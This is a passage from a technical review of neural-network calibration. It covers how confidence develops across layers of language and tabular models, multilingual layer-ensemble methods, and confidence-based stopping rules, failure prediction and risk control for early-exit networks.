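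Even in Phi-2, the result is weak evidence for a separate confidence mechanism. The direction is an average of what the last layers add, so adding it earlier may just give a hidden layer part of the later computation. Adding any vector can also change the length of the hidden vector, and with it the confidence. A comparison with random directions of the same length would show how much of the improvement comes from the change in length.

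These results seem to contradict the U-shaped curve that Wang and Zhang found in image classifiers, where the last layers made calibration worse. Joshi and colleagues point to two differences, the type of network and the use of the logit lens instead of trained probes. A third difference is that Wang and Zhang fitted a temperature to every probe before measuring its ECE. The overshoot at layer 28 was measured without this correction, and a temperature fitted to that layer might remove much of it. Without one, an early exit at layer 28 would give nearly the final accuracy but much worse calibration.

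### The correction on real and fake news

Singh and colleagues found the same late correction in a different task, judging whether a news article is real or fake. They tested LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on the PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN article collections. The models had no training for the task. In all nine combinations of model and collection, accuracy rose in the upper layers, confidence rose above it, and the last layers brought confidence back down.

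Confidence came closer to accuracy on easier articles. On LUN, LLaMA-3-8B ended with an accuracy of 86.9% and an ECE of 0.016. On GossipCop, where the three models were least accurate (59% to 62%), the final ECE was between 0.17 and 0.29, so considerable overconfidence remained after the correction.

Singh and colleagues also tested the models on articles that a language model had rewritten so that fake stories imitated CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones imitated the tabloids *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. Pairing each style for fake stories with each style for real ones gave four test sets. Averaged over the four, the accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B on LUN fell from 0.87 to about 0.49, and its ECE rose from 0.016 to about 0.34. With the most damaging pairing, every model did worse than random guessing on every collection. Confidence stayed high in the upper layers, so the last layers no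 longer brought it in line with accuracy.

A second experiment compared articles with versions rewritten in four tones. Across all combinations of model and collection, objective and neutral versions changed the ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10, while sensational and emotional versions raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. Singh and colleagues suggest that the alarmist tone makes both real and fake articles read as fake, which removes a cue the models rely on.

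All the rewritten articles came from one model, GPT-3.5, whose sensational articles may be unusually uniform. These articles might also damage the models' performance on any task. Singh and colleagues suggest testing this by having the models classify the topics of the same articles, which they did not do. The PolitiFact results are the least certain because that test set has only 90 articles.

Their results barely depend on how they computed confidence. They used either the top token's probability among all tokens or the probabilities of A and B alone, rescaled to add up to one, and the final ECE differed by at most about 0.05 between the two methods. That difference is small compared with the increase in ECE from rewriting the articles, but large compared with some of the ECEs on the original articles. For Mistral-7B on LUN, the ECE was 0.048 with the first method and 0.101 with the second.

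The failure resembles what happened when Hekler and colleagues fitted a temperature on clean images and applied it to corrupted ones. If the last layers learned from ordinary text how much to lower confidence, they would lower it by about the same amount on a misleading article, where accuracy is far lower.

### Late layers in tabular models

Balef and colleagues report a similar last stage in models that predict from tables of data. Their clearest evidence comes from tasks where the prediction is a number. They gave every layer its own trained decoder and scored the predictions by rank correlation, which depends only on their order, and by root mean squared error (RMSE), which also depends on their size. If a model predicts exactly half the price of every house, the order is perfect but the errors are large, and doubling every prediction would remove them.

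In the final layers, rank correlation no longer improved, but RMSE kept falling. Balef and colleagues conclude that these layers mainly refine calibration instead of adding new predictive features. Calibration here means that the predicted numbers have the right size, not that confidence matches accuracy.

For classification, their evidence is even less direct. With the model's original decoder, the ranking of examples became good in the middle layers, but accuracy averaged over the classes jumped only later. This can happen if the scores are in the right order but the cut-off between the classes is wrong. The entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, also kept changing after performance levelled off. Neither result is a measurement of ECE. Part of the last stage may also just put the features into the form that the original decoder needs.

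Later layers can also add accuracy. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, studied TabPFN-3, a newer model with 24 layers of this kind. They fitted a separate readout at each layer, and average accuracy over 72 tasks rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at layer 23. For 72% of the examples, the predicted class had settled by layer 9, although the features kept changing. Examples near the border between classes gained the most from the later layers.

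Accuracy develops differently across the layers of other tabular models. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the accuracy of probes on TabPFNv2 is close to chance for most of the network, then jumps from 0.47 to 0.78 between layers 8 and 9. In TabICLv2, a simple classifier on the features after the first main layer reaches 0.824, compared with 0.864 for the whole model. It is therefore more plausible that the late layers mostly adjust the scale of predictions in TabICLv2 than in TabPFNv2.

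### Languages other than English

Zhou and colleagues tested eight families of language models in more than 100 languages. Their main test was MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU, with 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages including English. They used the model's final answer at every layer, so only the confidence changed and accuracy stayed the same.

The 8-billion-weight chat version of LLaMA3 had a final-layer ECE of 4.6% in English and 23.1% on average in the other languages. Aya, a model built for many languages, had an ECE of 20.7% in English and 26.8% in the others. Aya was overconfident in every language. LLaMA3 was underconfident on average outside English, with a confidence of 34.5% and an accuracy of 41.2%.

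This average gap of about 7 points is much smaller than the ECE of 23.1%, so LLaMA3's confidence must have been too low for some answers and too high for others. In Bengali, its average confidence was 34.6% and its accuracy 35.2%, yet the ECE was 24.9%. A single temperature can't correct errors in both directions. In Chinese, accuracy was 23.1%, below random guessing, and Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration at all when accuracy is that low.

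In English, LLaMA3's calibration improved with depth and was best at the final layer. For most other languages, the ECE was lowest at a late hidden layer and rose again towards the end. The best-calibrated layers started at about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya. The same pattern appeared in the other model families and in an 80-layer LLaMA with 70 billion weights.

Zhou and colleagues turned this into three ways of computing confidence, none of which changes the model or its answers:

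- The best-layer method uses the one hidden layer with the lowest average ECE across languages.
- The good-layers method averages the probabilities from all layers that have a lower average ECE than the final layer.
- Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE) makes a separate selection for each language.

For a language $k$ and a model with $L$ layers, LACE selects the layers

$$G_k = \{\ell : \text{ECE}_\ell^{(k)} < \text{ECE}_L^{(k)}\}$$

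and averages their probabilities. Zhou and colleagues chose the layers on one set of questions and measured the results on another. The table gives averages over the 15 languages of MMMLU.

| Source of confidence | LLaMA3 ECE (%) | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE (%) | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.44 | 0.641 | 24.39 | 0.683 |
| Final layer with one temperature | 23.35 | 0.641 | 15.40 | 0.683 |
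| Best single layer | 14.28 | 0.714 | 17.57 | 0.667 |
| Average of good layers | 11.84 | 0.739 | 13.10 | 0.686 |
| Layers chosen per language | 5.96 | 0.729 | 11.42 | 0.684 |

For LLaMA3, using the hidden layers improved the size of the confidence and also raised the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones from 0.641 to about 0.73. Rescaling the final layer's confidence can't produce such a gain, so LLaMA3's late hidden layers hold information about errors in other languages that is missing from the final confidence.

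The advantage is smaller for Aya. Its AUROC fell with the best single layer and hardly changed with the other two methods. Isotonic regression, which corrects the confidences without reversing their order, cut the ECE of Aya's final layer to 9.15%, lower than the 11.42% that LACE reached without further correction.

LACE reached 3.45% for Aya with isotonic regression added, but the comparison with the final layer favours LACE. Zhou and colleagues corrected LACE separately for each language, but fitted a single correction for all languages to the final layer. A final layer corrected separately for each language would be a fairer baseline.

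### The cost of choosing layers

LACE needs labelled questions in every language. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 for each, and repeated the layer selection with fewer to see how many are necessary. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of layers in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap with the original selection was 0.88 with 500 questions and 0.51 with 100, so a language with few labelled questions may get quite different layers.

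The best layers to use also depend on the kind of question. When Zhou and colleagues chose layers on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, and used them on MMMLU, LLaMA3's ECE fell from 22.2% to 15.6%. Choosing the layers on MMMLU questions lowered it to 5.96%. Mistakes in identifying the language matter little. Giving 20% of the questions a random wrong language label raised the ECE only from 5.96% to 6.29%.

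Zhou and colleagues also tested LLaMA3 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The model wrote out a solution to each problem, and they calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the solution. One of their two analyses gave much more optimistic results than the other.

In one multilingual experiment, the best layer was the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on the same problems used to report the result. With one confidence measure, the ECE in French was 42.5% at the final layer and 5.1% at the best layer. In Bengali, it was 66.0% and 1.6%. Across the seven languages other than English, the ECE at the best layers averaged 6.6% with this measure and 16.1% with another.

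The Bengali result may be less useful than it looks. The model solved only 18% of the problems, so a layer could reach an ECE near zero just by giving every solution a confidence of about 0.18, like the base-rate readout for cats and dogs.

In the second analysis, they chose layers on one part of the data, tested them on the rest, and averaged over 20 random splits. LACE cut the average ECE in the other languages from 38.4% to 19.3%, a large improvement but a smaller one than when the layers were picked on the test problems. In English, LACE raised the ECE from 14.75% to 18.09%. On MKQA, a collection of factual questions with free-form answers, the ECE rose from 15.5% to 18.2%.

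With enough data, this should not happen often, because LACE selects only layers that beat the final one on the examples used to choose the layer. But this experiment had only 100 examples per language, and with so few, a hidden layer can look better by chance. The risk was greatest for English because its final layer was already the best calibrated. A simple safeguard would be to keep the final layer unless a hidden layer beats it by a clear margin.

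### How both patterns can hold

The findings of Joshi and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Joshi and colleagues tested models in English on MMLU, and Zhou and colleagues also found that the final layer was best calibrated for LLaMA3 in English. The curves differ in shape partly because one group measured confidence in each layer's own answer and the other measured confidence in the final answer. The findings do conflict for other languages, where the last layers make calibration worse.

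One explanation, which neither group tested, is that the last layers lower confidence by an amount that suits English. In English, LLaMA3's final confidence of 58.8% is close to its accuracy of 61.2%. The same reduction could be too large for other languages, where the model ends up underconfident, and a layer partway through the reduction would then be better calibrated than the last one. This would explain only part of the error, since LLaMA3 is also overconfident in some answers outside English.

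Zhou and colleagues offer a broader explanation. Earlier work found that late hidden layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, while the final layers turn it into words of a particular language. If most of the training was in English, these final layers may fit English best. Results from Qwen models support the idea that training languages matter. The gap in ECE between English and other languages was 5.5 points in Qwen2.5, which was trained on text in 29 languages, and 1.6 points in Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119.

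In an overconfident model such as Aya, a hidden layer may be well calibrated simply because confidence rises with depth. The probability of the final answer starts close to zero in the early layers and ends too high, so average confidence has to match accuracy somewhere in between, and the ECE is likely to be low near that point. Taking the confidence from there would improve calibration without ranking correct answers above wrong ones any better, which is roughly what happened with Aya.

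The correction is not always helpful in English either. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions in free form. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and a chat model made from it by further training. The LLaMA-3.1-8B base model had an ECE of 0.018, and its chat model had an ECE of 0.262. The same chat model had an ECE of only 0.046 on Zhou and colleagues' English multiple-choice questions.

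Part of this increase comes from the format of the prompt. Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The chat version of LLaMA-3-8B gave 637 such answers in its usual chat format and 108 in plain text, while the base model gave 18. For this model, the format explains more of the increase than the changed weights do, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to the weights.

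Huang and colleagues also used the logit lens to find where the confidence arises, and found that the last layers raised it. In Mistral-7B, the lead of a wrong answer over its rivals stayed near zero for most of the network and grew sharply in roughly the last 15% of the layers. The lead had to grow somewhere, because they examined only answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95. Their finding is that it grew so late, and that confident right and wrong answers followed nearly the same path through the middle layers.

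*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets. The probability of the final answer jumped at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong, although more capable models may behave differently. The layer at which the probability jumps is therefore a poor sign of whether the answer is right, which is one reason some researchers train probes to predict correctness directly.

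## Confidence as the rule for stopping early

A network with early exits needs a rule for when to stop. The most common rule compares an exit's confidence with a threshold, $\tau$. If $c_m(x)$ is the confidence of exit $m$ on input $x$, the network stops at exit

$$m^*(x) = \min \{ m : c_m(x) \ge \tau \}$$

and returns that exit's answer. If no exit reaches the threshold, the network runs all its layers and returns the final output. Suppose three exits give a photograph confidences of 0.55, 0.72 and 0.93. With a threshold of 0.9 the network stops at the third exit, and with a threshold of 0.7 it stops at the second.

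A lower threshold saves computation but usually lowers accuracy. Researchers therefore run a network with many thresholds and plot its accuracy against the average computation per input. One way of computing confidence is better than another if it gives higher accuracy for the same computation.

### The argument for calibrated exits

Many researchers expect better-calibrated exits to do better on this test. They reason that exits are overconfident, so wrong answers pass the threshold and the network stops on inputs that its later layers would have classified correctly. *SQUAD* (2026), for example, says poor calibration often makes confidence thresholds unreliable. Meronen (2024), in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, made exits less overconfident, combined their predictions and beat a standard MSDNet on three image collections.

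Exits trained together with the network are often overconfident. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, trained an MSDNet with eight exits on CIFAR-100 and found that the uncorrected ECE grew with depth. The sixth exit was right on 74.2% of the images and had an ECE of 0.102. They also trained a vision transformer with a classifier at every layer. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, this network stopped at layer 5 on a plain photograph of a snake and gave the wrong answer.

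Calibrating the exits doesn't necessarily give more accuracy for the same computation. In *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does and found cases where it doesn't. Their 2026 paper, *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, adds a theory and a replacement for calibration.

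### A calibrated exit that cannot choose

If an exit classifies 70 of 100 images correctly and gives every image a confidence of 0.70, its ECE is zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose another exit gives the same answers, but with a confidence of 0.99 when it is right and 0.90 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 0.28, which is very poor. Yet every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1.

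Suppose both exits are halfway through the network, and the final output is right on the same 70 images and on 20 of the other 30. With the overconfident exit and a threshold of 0.95, the network stops early on the 70 images the exit gets right and continues on the other 30. It gets 90 images right and uses 65% of the full computation on average.

With the calibrated exit, every threshold either stops all the images, giving 70% accuracy, or stops none, giving 90% accuracy with the full computation. Sending 30 images onwards at random would also use 65% of the computation, but would get only about 76 images right in total.

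The overconfident exit does badly if someone chooses the threshold without looking at data. A person who wants 80% accuracy and sets the threshold at 0.80 would stop all 100 images, and 30 of the answers would be wrong.

### Thresholds that depend only on the order

Engineers often choose a threshold to fit a computing budget. *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (2026) gives the calculation for a network with one exit. If the exit comes after a fraction $\mu$ of the computation and the budget is a fraction $b$, the share of inputs that must stop there is

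$$p_{\text{exit}} = \frac{1 - b}{1 - \mu}.$$

If an early exit uses 50% of the full network's compute and the budget is an average of 65%, 0.35 / 0.5, or 70%, of examples must stop at that exit. The engineer then runs held-out examples through the network and sets the confidence threshold so that the most confident 70% stop there.

With a threshold chosen this way, only the order of the confidences matters. If a correction lowers all the confidences but keeps their order, the threshold falls too, and the same images stop early.

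In their 2025 paper, Kubaty and colleagues changed the confidences of an MSDNet's exits with a formula that preserves their order. With 100 classes, it can turn a confidence of 0.80 into 0.11 or 0.98. The ECE became much worse, but accuracy for a given amount of computation stayed almost the same. Accuracy had to hold up because they used the procedure of MSDNet's designers, which assigns each exit a share of the inputs, so only the order of the confidences matters. The experiment shows that ECE can be a poor guide to early exiting, but not that this holds when people choose thresholds in other ways.

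Temperature scaling is different, because it can change the order of two inputs. For a single input it keeps the classes in the same order, but the confidence after scaling depends on all the probabilities and not just the largest. Kubaty and colleagues give an example with four classes:

| Image | Probabilities | Confidence at $T = 1$ | At $T = 0.3$ | At $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.594 | 0.328 |
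| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.771 | 0.296 |

Image A's second-highest score is close to its highest, and image B's is not. At a very low temperature, the confidence ranking depends mainly on the gap between the two highest scores, so B ranks higher. At a very high temperature, it depends on how far the highest score is above the average, so A ranks higher.

Changing an exit's temperature can improve its stopping decisions without improving its calibration, and can also make those decisions worse. Kubaty and colleagues calibrated an MSDNet on CIFAR-100, then multiplied the temperature of every exit by 0.3 to make the exits overconfident or by 3 to make them underconfident. The overconfident exits were more accurate than the calibrated ones for the same computation, despite a much higher ECE. A likely reason is that the gap between the top two classes was a better sign of a right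 answer.

The result agrees with *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, which reports that most calibration methods for ordinary networks are useless or harmful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Why later exits must tell inputs apart better

A measure of one exit's calibration leaves out what the later exits can do. To see why, suppose that every exit gave the true probability of each class for each input:

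$$f^m_y(x) = P(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every exit } m,$$

where $f^m_y(x)$ is the probability that exit $m$ gives to class $y$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $m$, so all the exits would give the same probabilities. The network could always stop at the first exit, and the later layers would be a waste of computation.

Real exits can at best be calibrated relative to some grouping of the inputs:

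$$f^m_y(x) = P(y \mid \Phi_m(x)),$$

where $\Phi_m(x)$ is the group that exit $m$ puts $x$ into. Suppose the first exit is the base-rate readout, which gives cat and dog a probability of 0.5 on every photograph. A second exit separates pointed ears from floppy ears. If 80% of the animals with pointed ears are cats and 80% of those with floppy ears are dogs, the second exit is also calibrated when it gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Both exits have an ECE of zero, but the Brier score falls from 0.5 to 0.32.

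A third exit could ignore the ears and sort the animals by colour. If colour predicts the animal only 60% of the time, this exit is calibrated when it assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It is less accurate than the second exit, although it uses more computation and all three are perfectly calibrated.

Kubaty and colleagues prove that calibrated exits improve with depth, on average, if each exit refines the groups of the one before, meaning that it may split a group but may not mix members of different groups. In the example, the third exit would have to keep the ear groups and divide them further by colour. They say that measuring such groups in a real network is nearly impossible when the inputs are complex, and they have no training method that guarantees refinement. The theorem therefore gives a condition that calibration alone doesn't cover, but engineers can't use it to check a network.

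### Inputs that every exit gets wrong

A calibrated confidence of 0.6 can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, as with a badly blurred photograph, or the limits of the early layers, as with a clear photograph of an animal in an unusual pose. With a threshold of 0.9, both photographs continue to later layers, although those layers can help only with the clear one. The blurred photograph goes through the whole network and probably still ends with a low confidence.

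As Kubaty and colleagues point out, the threshold rule spends the most computation on inputs that no exit can classify. If all the exits are wrong, the network should stop at the first one, because the answer will be wrong anyway. They define the best decision at exit $m$ as

$$s_m = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{stop}) & \text{if } \hat{y}_m = y, \text{ or if } \hat{y}_e \ne y \text{ for every } e \ge m, \\ 0 \ (\text{continue}) & \text{otherwise}, \end{cases}$$

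where $\hat{y}_m$ is the answer of exit $m$ and $y$ is the true label. The network should continue only if the present answer is wrong and some later answer is right.

Of the 100 images in the example, ten are wrong at both the exit and the final output. If they also stop at the exit, only 20 images continue. Accuracy stays at 90%, and average computation falls from 65% to 60%.

No network can apply this rule directly, because it has neither the true label nor the predictions of its later exits. It can only estimate the chance that $s_m$ equals 1. Kubaty and colleagues call this task early-exit failure prediction.

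The target is also a simplification, because it is the same for an input that the next exit would get right and one that only the last layer would get right, although the second needs far more computation. Kubaty and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for later work.

### One label for all the exits

Their theory includes a formula for the chance that stopping is the best decision:

$$P(s_m = 1 \mid x) = P(\hat{y}_m = y \mid x) + \prod_{e=m}^{M} P(\hat{y}_e \ne y \mid x).$$

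The first term is the chance that exit $m$ is right, and the product is meant to be the chance that this exit and all the later ones are wrong. (Each exit's answer here is a random draw from its probabilities, whereas real networks return the most probable class.)

Multiplying the chances of error is correct only if the errors are independent, and they usually aren't, because whether each exit is right depends on the same true label. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and two exits both give "cat" a probability of 1. Each exit is wrong with a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. But both are wrong whenever the animal is a dog, so the true chance is 0.5. The formula gives 0.75 as the chance that the first exit should stop. The correct value is 1, since the second exit always gives the same answer. With five such exits, the formula would give only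 0.53.

One can correct the formula by multiplying separately for each possible label and then averaging over the labels:

$$\sum_k P(y = k \mid x) \prod_{e=m}^{M} \bigl(1 - f^e_k(x)\bigr).$$

The mistake doesn't undermine their main results. They use the formula to prove that, when each exit refines the groups of the one before, stopping becomes more likely with depth on average. The proof still works with the corrected sum, because moving to the next exit removes a factor no larger than 1 from each product. Their experiments don't use the formula, since they train on observed outcomes.

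### Training a score for stopping

Kubaty and colleagues froze a network that already had exits and attached a small extra network to each exit. Each extra network takes as input the exit's five highest probabilities and the probabilities that earlier exits gave to the same classes. They trained these networks on held-out images to predict $s_m$, and used the predictions in place of confidence. Together, the extra networks add about 0.001% to the computation of a ResNet-34.

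The table gives accuracy in per cent when the network may use 25%, 50% or 75% of the full computation. The ECE is an average over the exits.

| Network and data | Stopping score | 25% | 50% | 75% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | Confidence | 71.38 | 75.01 | 75.48 | 0.21 |
| | Temperature-scaled confidence | 71.92 | 75.30 | 75.46 | 0.02 |
| | Failure prediction | 73.27 | 75.66 | 75.58 | 0.15 |
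| ViT-Small, ImageNet | Confidence | 39.67 | 71.03 | 80.19 | 0.16 |
| | Temperature-scaled confidence | 39.40 | 72.04 | 80.34 | 0.02 |
| | Failure prediction | 40.18 | 72.45 | 80.41 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | Confidence | 33.99 | 62.16 | 76.88 | 0.18 |
| | Temperature-scaled confidence | 33.70 | 62.99 | 77.49 | 0.02 |
| | Failure prediction | 34.50 | 63.46 | 77.57 | 0.15 |

Failure prediction was the most accurate in all nine comparisons, although temperature scaling always had the lowest ECE. The gains over temperature scaling were modest. They were largest, at 1.35 points, for the MSDNet with the smallest budget, and nearly disappeared at 75% of the computation, where most images can run deep into the network. Temperature scaling also improved accuracy in most cases. Since Kubaty and colleagues set the thresholds by the share of images that should stop, this improvement must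 come from ordering the images better rather than from better calibration.

The gain from failure prediction might come from the extra network and not from the new target. Kubaty and colleagues checked this with a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet by training the same kind of extra network to predict only whether the present exit was right. At 25% of the computation, accuracy was 48.2% with plain confidence, 48.9% with temperature scaling, 49.1% with the correctness target and 50.7% with the full target. Including the hopeless images in the target therefore accounts for most of the gain at this budget. At 75% of the computation, accuracy was 65.7% with plain confidence, 66.6% with the correctness target and 67.0% with the full target, so the correctness target alone gave about two-thirds of the gain.

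They also propose comparing exits by the AUROC of their scores, counting the cases where stopping is best as positives. For the MSDNet, the AUROC rose with accuracy at the smallest budget, from 0.82 with plain confidence to 0.83 with temperature scaling and 0.86 with failure prediction. It is an imperfect guide, since for EfficientNet it was 0.76 with both temperature scaling and failure prediction, but their accuracies differed by up to 0.8 points.

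### Two numbers for the user

A score trained on $s_m$ estimates the probability that stopping is the best decision, not the probability that the answer is right. At a score of 0.95, stopping is very probably best, but this can be because the answer is right or because later layers would get the image wrong too. Someone who reads the 0.95 as confidence in the answer would trust some of the network's worst answers. In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, the ECE of this score was 0.26.

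A system that shows its confidence to users may therefore need two numbers, one for deciding when to stop and one for the chance that the answer is right. The second is easy to get, because the extra network trained to predict correctness had an ECE of only 0.01 and adds almost no computation. Engineers should fit it on held-out images that leave at the exit where it will be used, because the stopping score selects an unusual mixture of images the network gets right and images it would get wrong at any exit. A probability calibrated on all images may be wrong for this mixture.

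Neither number is reliable when the test images differ from the training images. Kubaty and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with exits on photographs and tested it on five other kinds of images, such as paintings and sketches. Failure prediction was more accurate than temperature scaling in 10 of 15 comparisons, but its ECE was between 0.51 and 0.76. Their table shows that temperature scaling raised the ECE on all five kinds of images, for example from 0.04 to 0.23 on sketches, although they write that it lowered the ECE.

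Hekler and colleagues found the same danger on corrupted images. Kubaty and colleagues trained their networks partly on blended images, which tends to make confidence too low. If the exits were underconfident on photographs, temperature scaling would have raised their confidence, making it too high on unfamiliar images.

### When the threshold is a promise about accuracy

Someone with a fixed computing budget can set the threshold by the share of inputs that should stop early. Calibration is especially important for people who instead need a certain accuracy and want to know which threshold will give it, because a calibrated confidence of 0.8 means that about 80% of such predictions are correct, whichever exit they come from.

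Mofakhami and colleagues use this idea in a method they call performance control. For each exit, they sort held-out images into 50 bins by confidence and record the accuracy in each bin. When a new image reaches an exit, the network stops if the recorded accuracy for that image's bin is at least the target, $\delta$. All the exits use the same target, which avoids searching for a separate threshold at each one. With eight layers and ten candidate thresholds for each, trying every combination would take 10⁸ tests.

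On CIFAR-100 with a target accuracy of 73%, a large MSDNet with plain confidence thresholds reached 72.72% and used 2.43 layers on average. A version of performance control that smooths the accuracies in the bins reached 73.97% with 3.02 layers. The second method controlled accuracy better, but it used about a quarter more layers, so the comparison isn't at equal computation. Temperature scaling followed by an ordinary threshold also improved on plain confidence. Mofakhami and colleagues say that the two approaches would perform similarly if the calibration were perfect.

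The method doesn't guarantee the target accuracy. The target applies only to images that leave early, and the last layer's accuracy on the rest may be lower. If half the images left early with 90% right and the last layer got 50% of the others right, overall accuracy would be 70%. Also, exit 3 receives only the images that exits 1 and 2 passed on, which are harder than average. If the bin accuracies are measured on all the held-out images, they may be too high for these harder ones.

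Mofakhami and colleagues also found that a large network with early exits can be more accurate than a small network that runs all its layers. Using no more computation than the small MSDNet, the large one classified 73.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 71.2% for the small one.

There is also a strong case for calibration when a phone must choose between answering itself and sending a slow request to a distant server. In *Calibration-Aided Edge Inference Offloading via Adaptive Model Partitioning of Deep Neural Networks*, Pacheco, Couto and Simeone placed an exit after the first layer of an image network. The phone returns the exit's answer if the exit's confidence reaches a target, and otherwise sends the features to the server, which runs the remaining layers. They fitted a temperature for the exit on 3,000 images and counted how often the phone's accuracy fell below the target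 in batches of 512 test images.

With the temperature correction, the exit never missed a target below 0.875. Without it, the exit missed a target of about 0.875 in roughly 40% of the batches. When Pacheco and colleagues added a time limit and required an accuracy of 0.85, the uncorrected system failed on at least 70% of the batches, whatever the limit. The corrected system could reduce this to about 10%.

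With a lax target of 0.75, the uncorrected exit sometimes did better. It was already accurate enough, and because its confidence was too high, it sent fewer images to the server and saved time.

### Risk control

A network with uncalibrated exits can still meet an accuracy target. One can test candidate thresholds on held-out data and pick the lowest one whose errors stay within a limit. Risk control does this with a statistical guarantee. The risk is the expected loss at a given threshold, and the user sets the maximum acceptable risk.

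Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, define the risk as the loss that early exits add to the full network's loss:

$$R(\tau) = E\bigl[\ell(\hat{y}_\tau, y) - \ell(\hat{y}_L, y)\bigr],$$

where $\hat{y}_\tau$ is the answer with threshold $\tau$, $\hat{y}_L$ is the final output and $\ell$ is the loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If no labels are available, the final output can take the place of the true label. The risk then measures how often the early answer differs from the final one.

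Picking the lowest threshold whose measured risk is within the limit $\varepsilon$ would often fail, because the held-out examples might be easy by chance. Jazbec and colleagues add a small safety margin and choose the lowest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the measured risk on $n$ held-out examples and $B$ is the largest possible loss. With 100 examples, a largest loss of 1 and a limit of 5%, the early exits may add four errors but not five, since (5 + 1) / 101 is 5.9%. With 1,000 examples, they may add 49.

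The method works with any confidence score, but a score that ranks inputs badly saves little computation. In the 100-image example, a threshold just above 0.90 lets the overconfident exit stop 70 images without adding errors. For the exit that always gives a confidence of 0.70, any threshold that stops images adds 20 errors. Risk control would reject all of these thresholds and run the full network every time.

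The formula controls the risk on average over many possible sets of held-out examples, so one unlucky set can still give a threshold that is too low. A stricter version keeps the risk within the limit for at least 90% of the sets. On ImageNet, with 100 held-out images and a risk limit of 5%, the first version cut the number of layers used by about 61%, averaged across four networks, and the stricter one by about 46%. The difference was smaller with 1,000 images.

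The limit is relative to the full network's error, so if the full network gets 25% of images wrong, a limit of 5% allows 30% in total. Jazbec and colleagues' method can also use the Brier score as the loss, which limits how much worse the exits' probabilities can be than the final ones. But if the final probabilities are overconfident, the exits' probabilities may be too.

The guarantee also covers only the average over all inputs. Suppose one photograph in ten was taken at night and all the added errors fall on these photographs. Accuracy on them could then drop by 50 points while overall accuracy drops by only 5. *SAFE-KD* (2026) offers a somewhat finer guarantee by giving each exit its own threshold and limiting the share of wrong answers among the inputs that leave there.

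### Risk control for whole texts

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) applied risk control to generated text. It used an eight-layer version of the language model T5, trained with an exit at every layer. The model can stop at a different layer for each token, but the limit on risk applies to the complete text, for example to how much worse a summary may be than the full model's. Errors that build up over many tokens therefore count against the threshold, unlike with the misleading per-token acceptance rates in Kaplan's arithmetic problems.

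They start with a high threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they test whether the evidence rules out an excessive loss. A simple form of the test computes

$$p = e^{-2n(\delta - \hat{E})^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the limit and $\hat{E}$ is the average loss on $n$ held-out texts, which must be below the limit. They keep the threshold if $p$ is at most 0.05 and stop lowering it at the first failure. With a limit of 0.10 and a measured loss of 0.05, $p$ is 0.007 for 1,000 texts but 0.61 for 100. The same threshold would pass with the larger set and fail with the smaller one. Jazbec and colleagues later replaced this test with a less cautious one that saved more computation under the same guarantee, especially with few examples.

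For news summaries with a limit of 0.05, the model used 1.73 of its eight layers per token on average and ran an estimated 3.5 times as fast. With a limit of 0.02, it used 3.75 layers and ran about twice as fast. These speeds depend on hardware that can do many calculations at once. Because the confidence score needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every exit, the model did about twice as many arithmetic operations as without early exits.

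### What the guarantee assumes

Risk control is valid only if the held-out examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution. If someone chooses a threshold on photographs and then uses the network on sketches, the guarantee no longer holds. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), which uses risk control for language models that receive misleading text, states the same-distribution condition explicitly. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) lists as an advantage that these methods need no assumptions about the distribution of the data, but this is true only of the distribution's shape.

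The threshold also depends on which held-out examples are used to set it. *LYNX* (2025) uses a probe's confidence to end a reasoning model's written reasoning early, because it found fixed thresholds unreliable across datasets. It computes the threshold from the probe's scores on examples with right answers, and reports that this keeps the share of wrong early exits near a chosen level. But a threshold set this way limits how many right answers are blocked and can't by itself limit how many wrong answers pass, because that also depends on the probe's scores for wrong answers and on how common they are.

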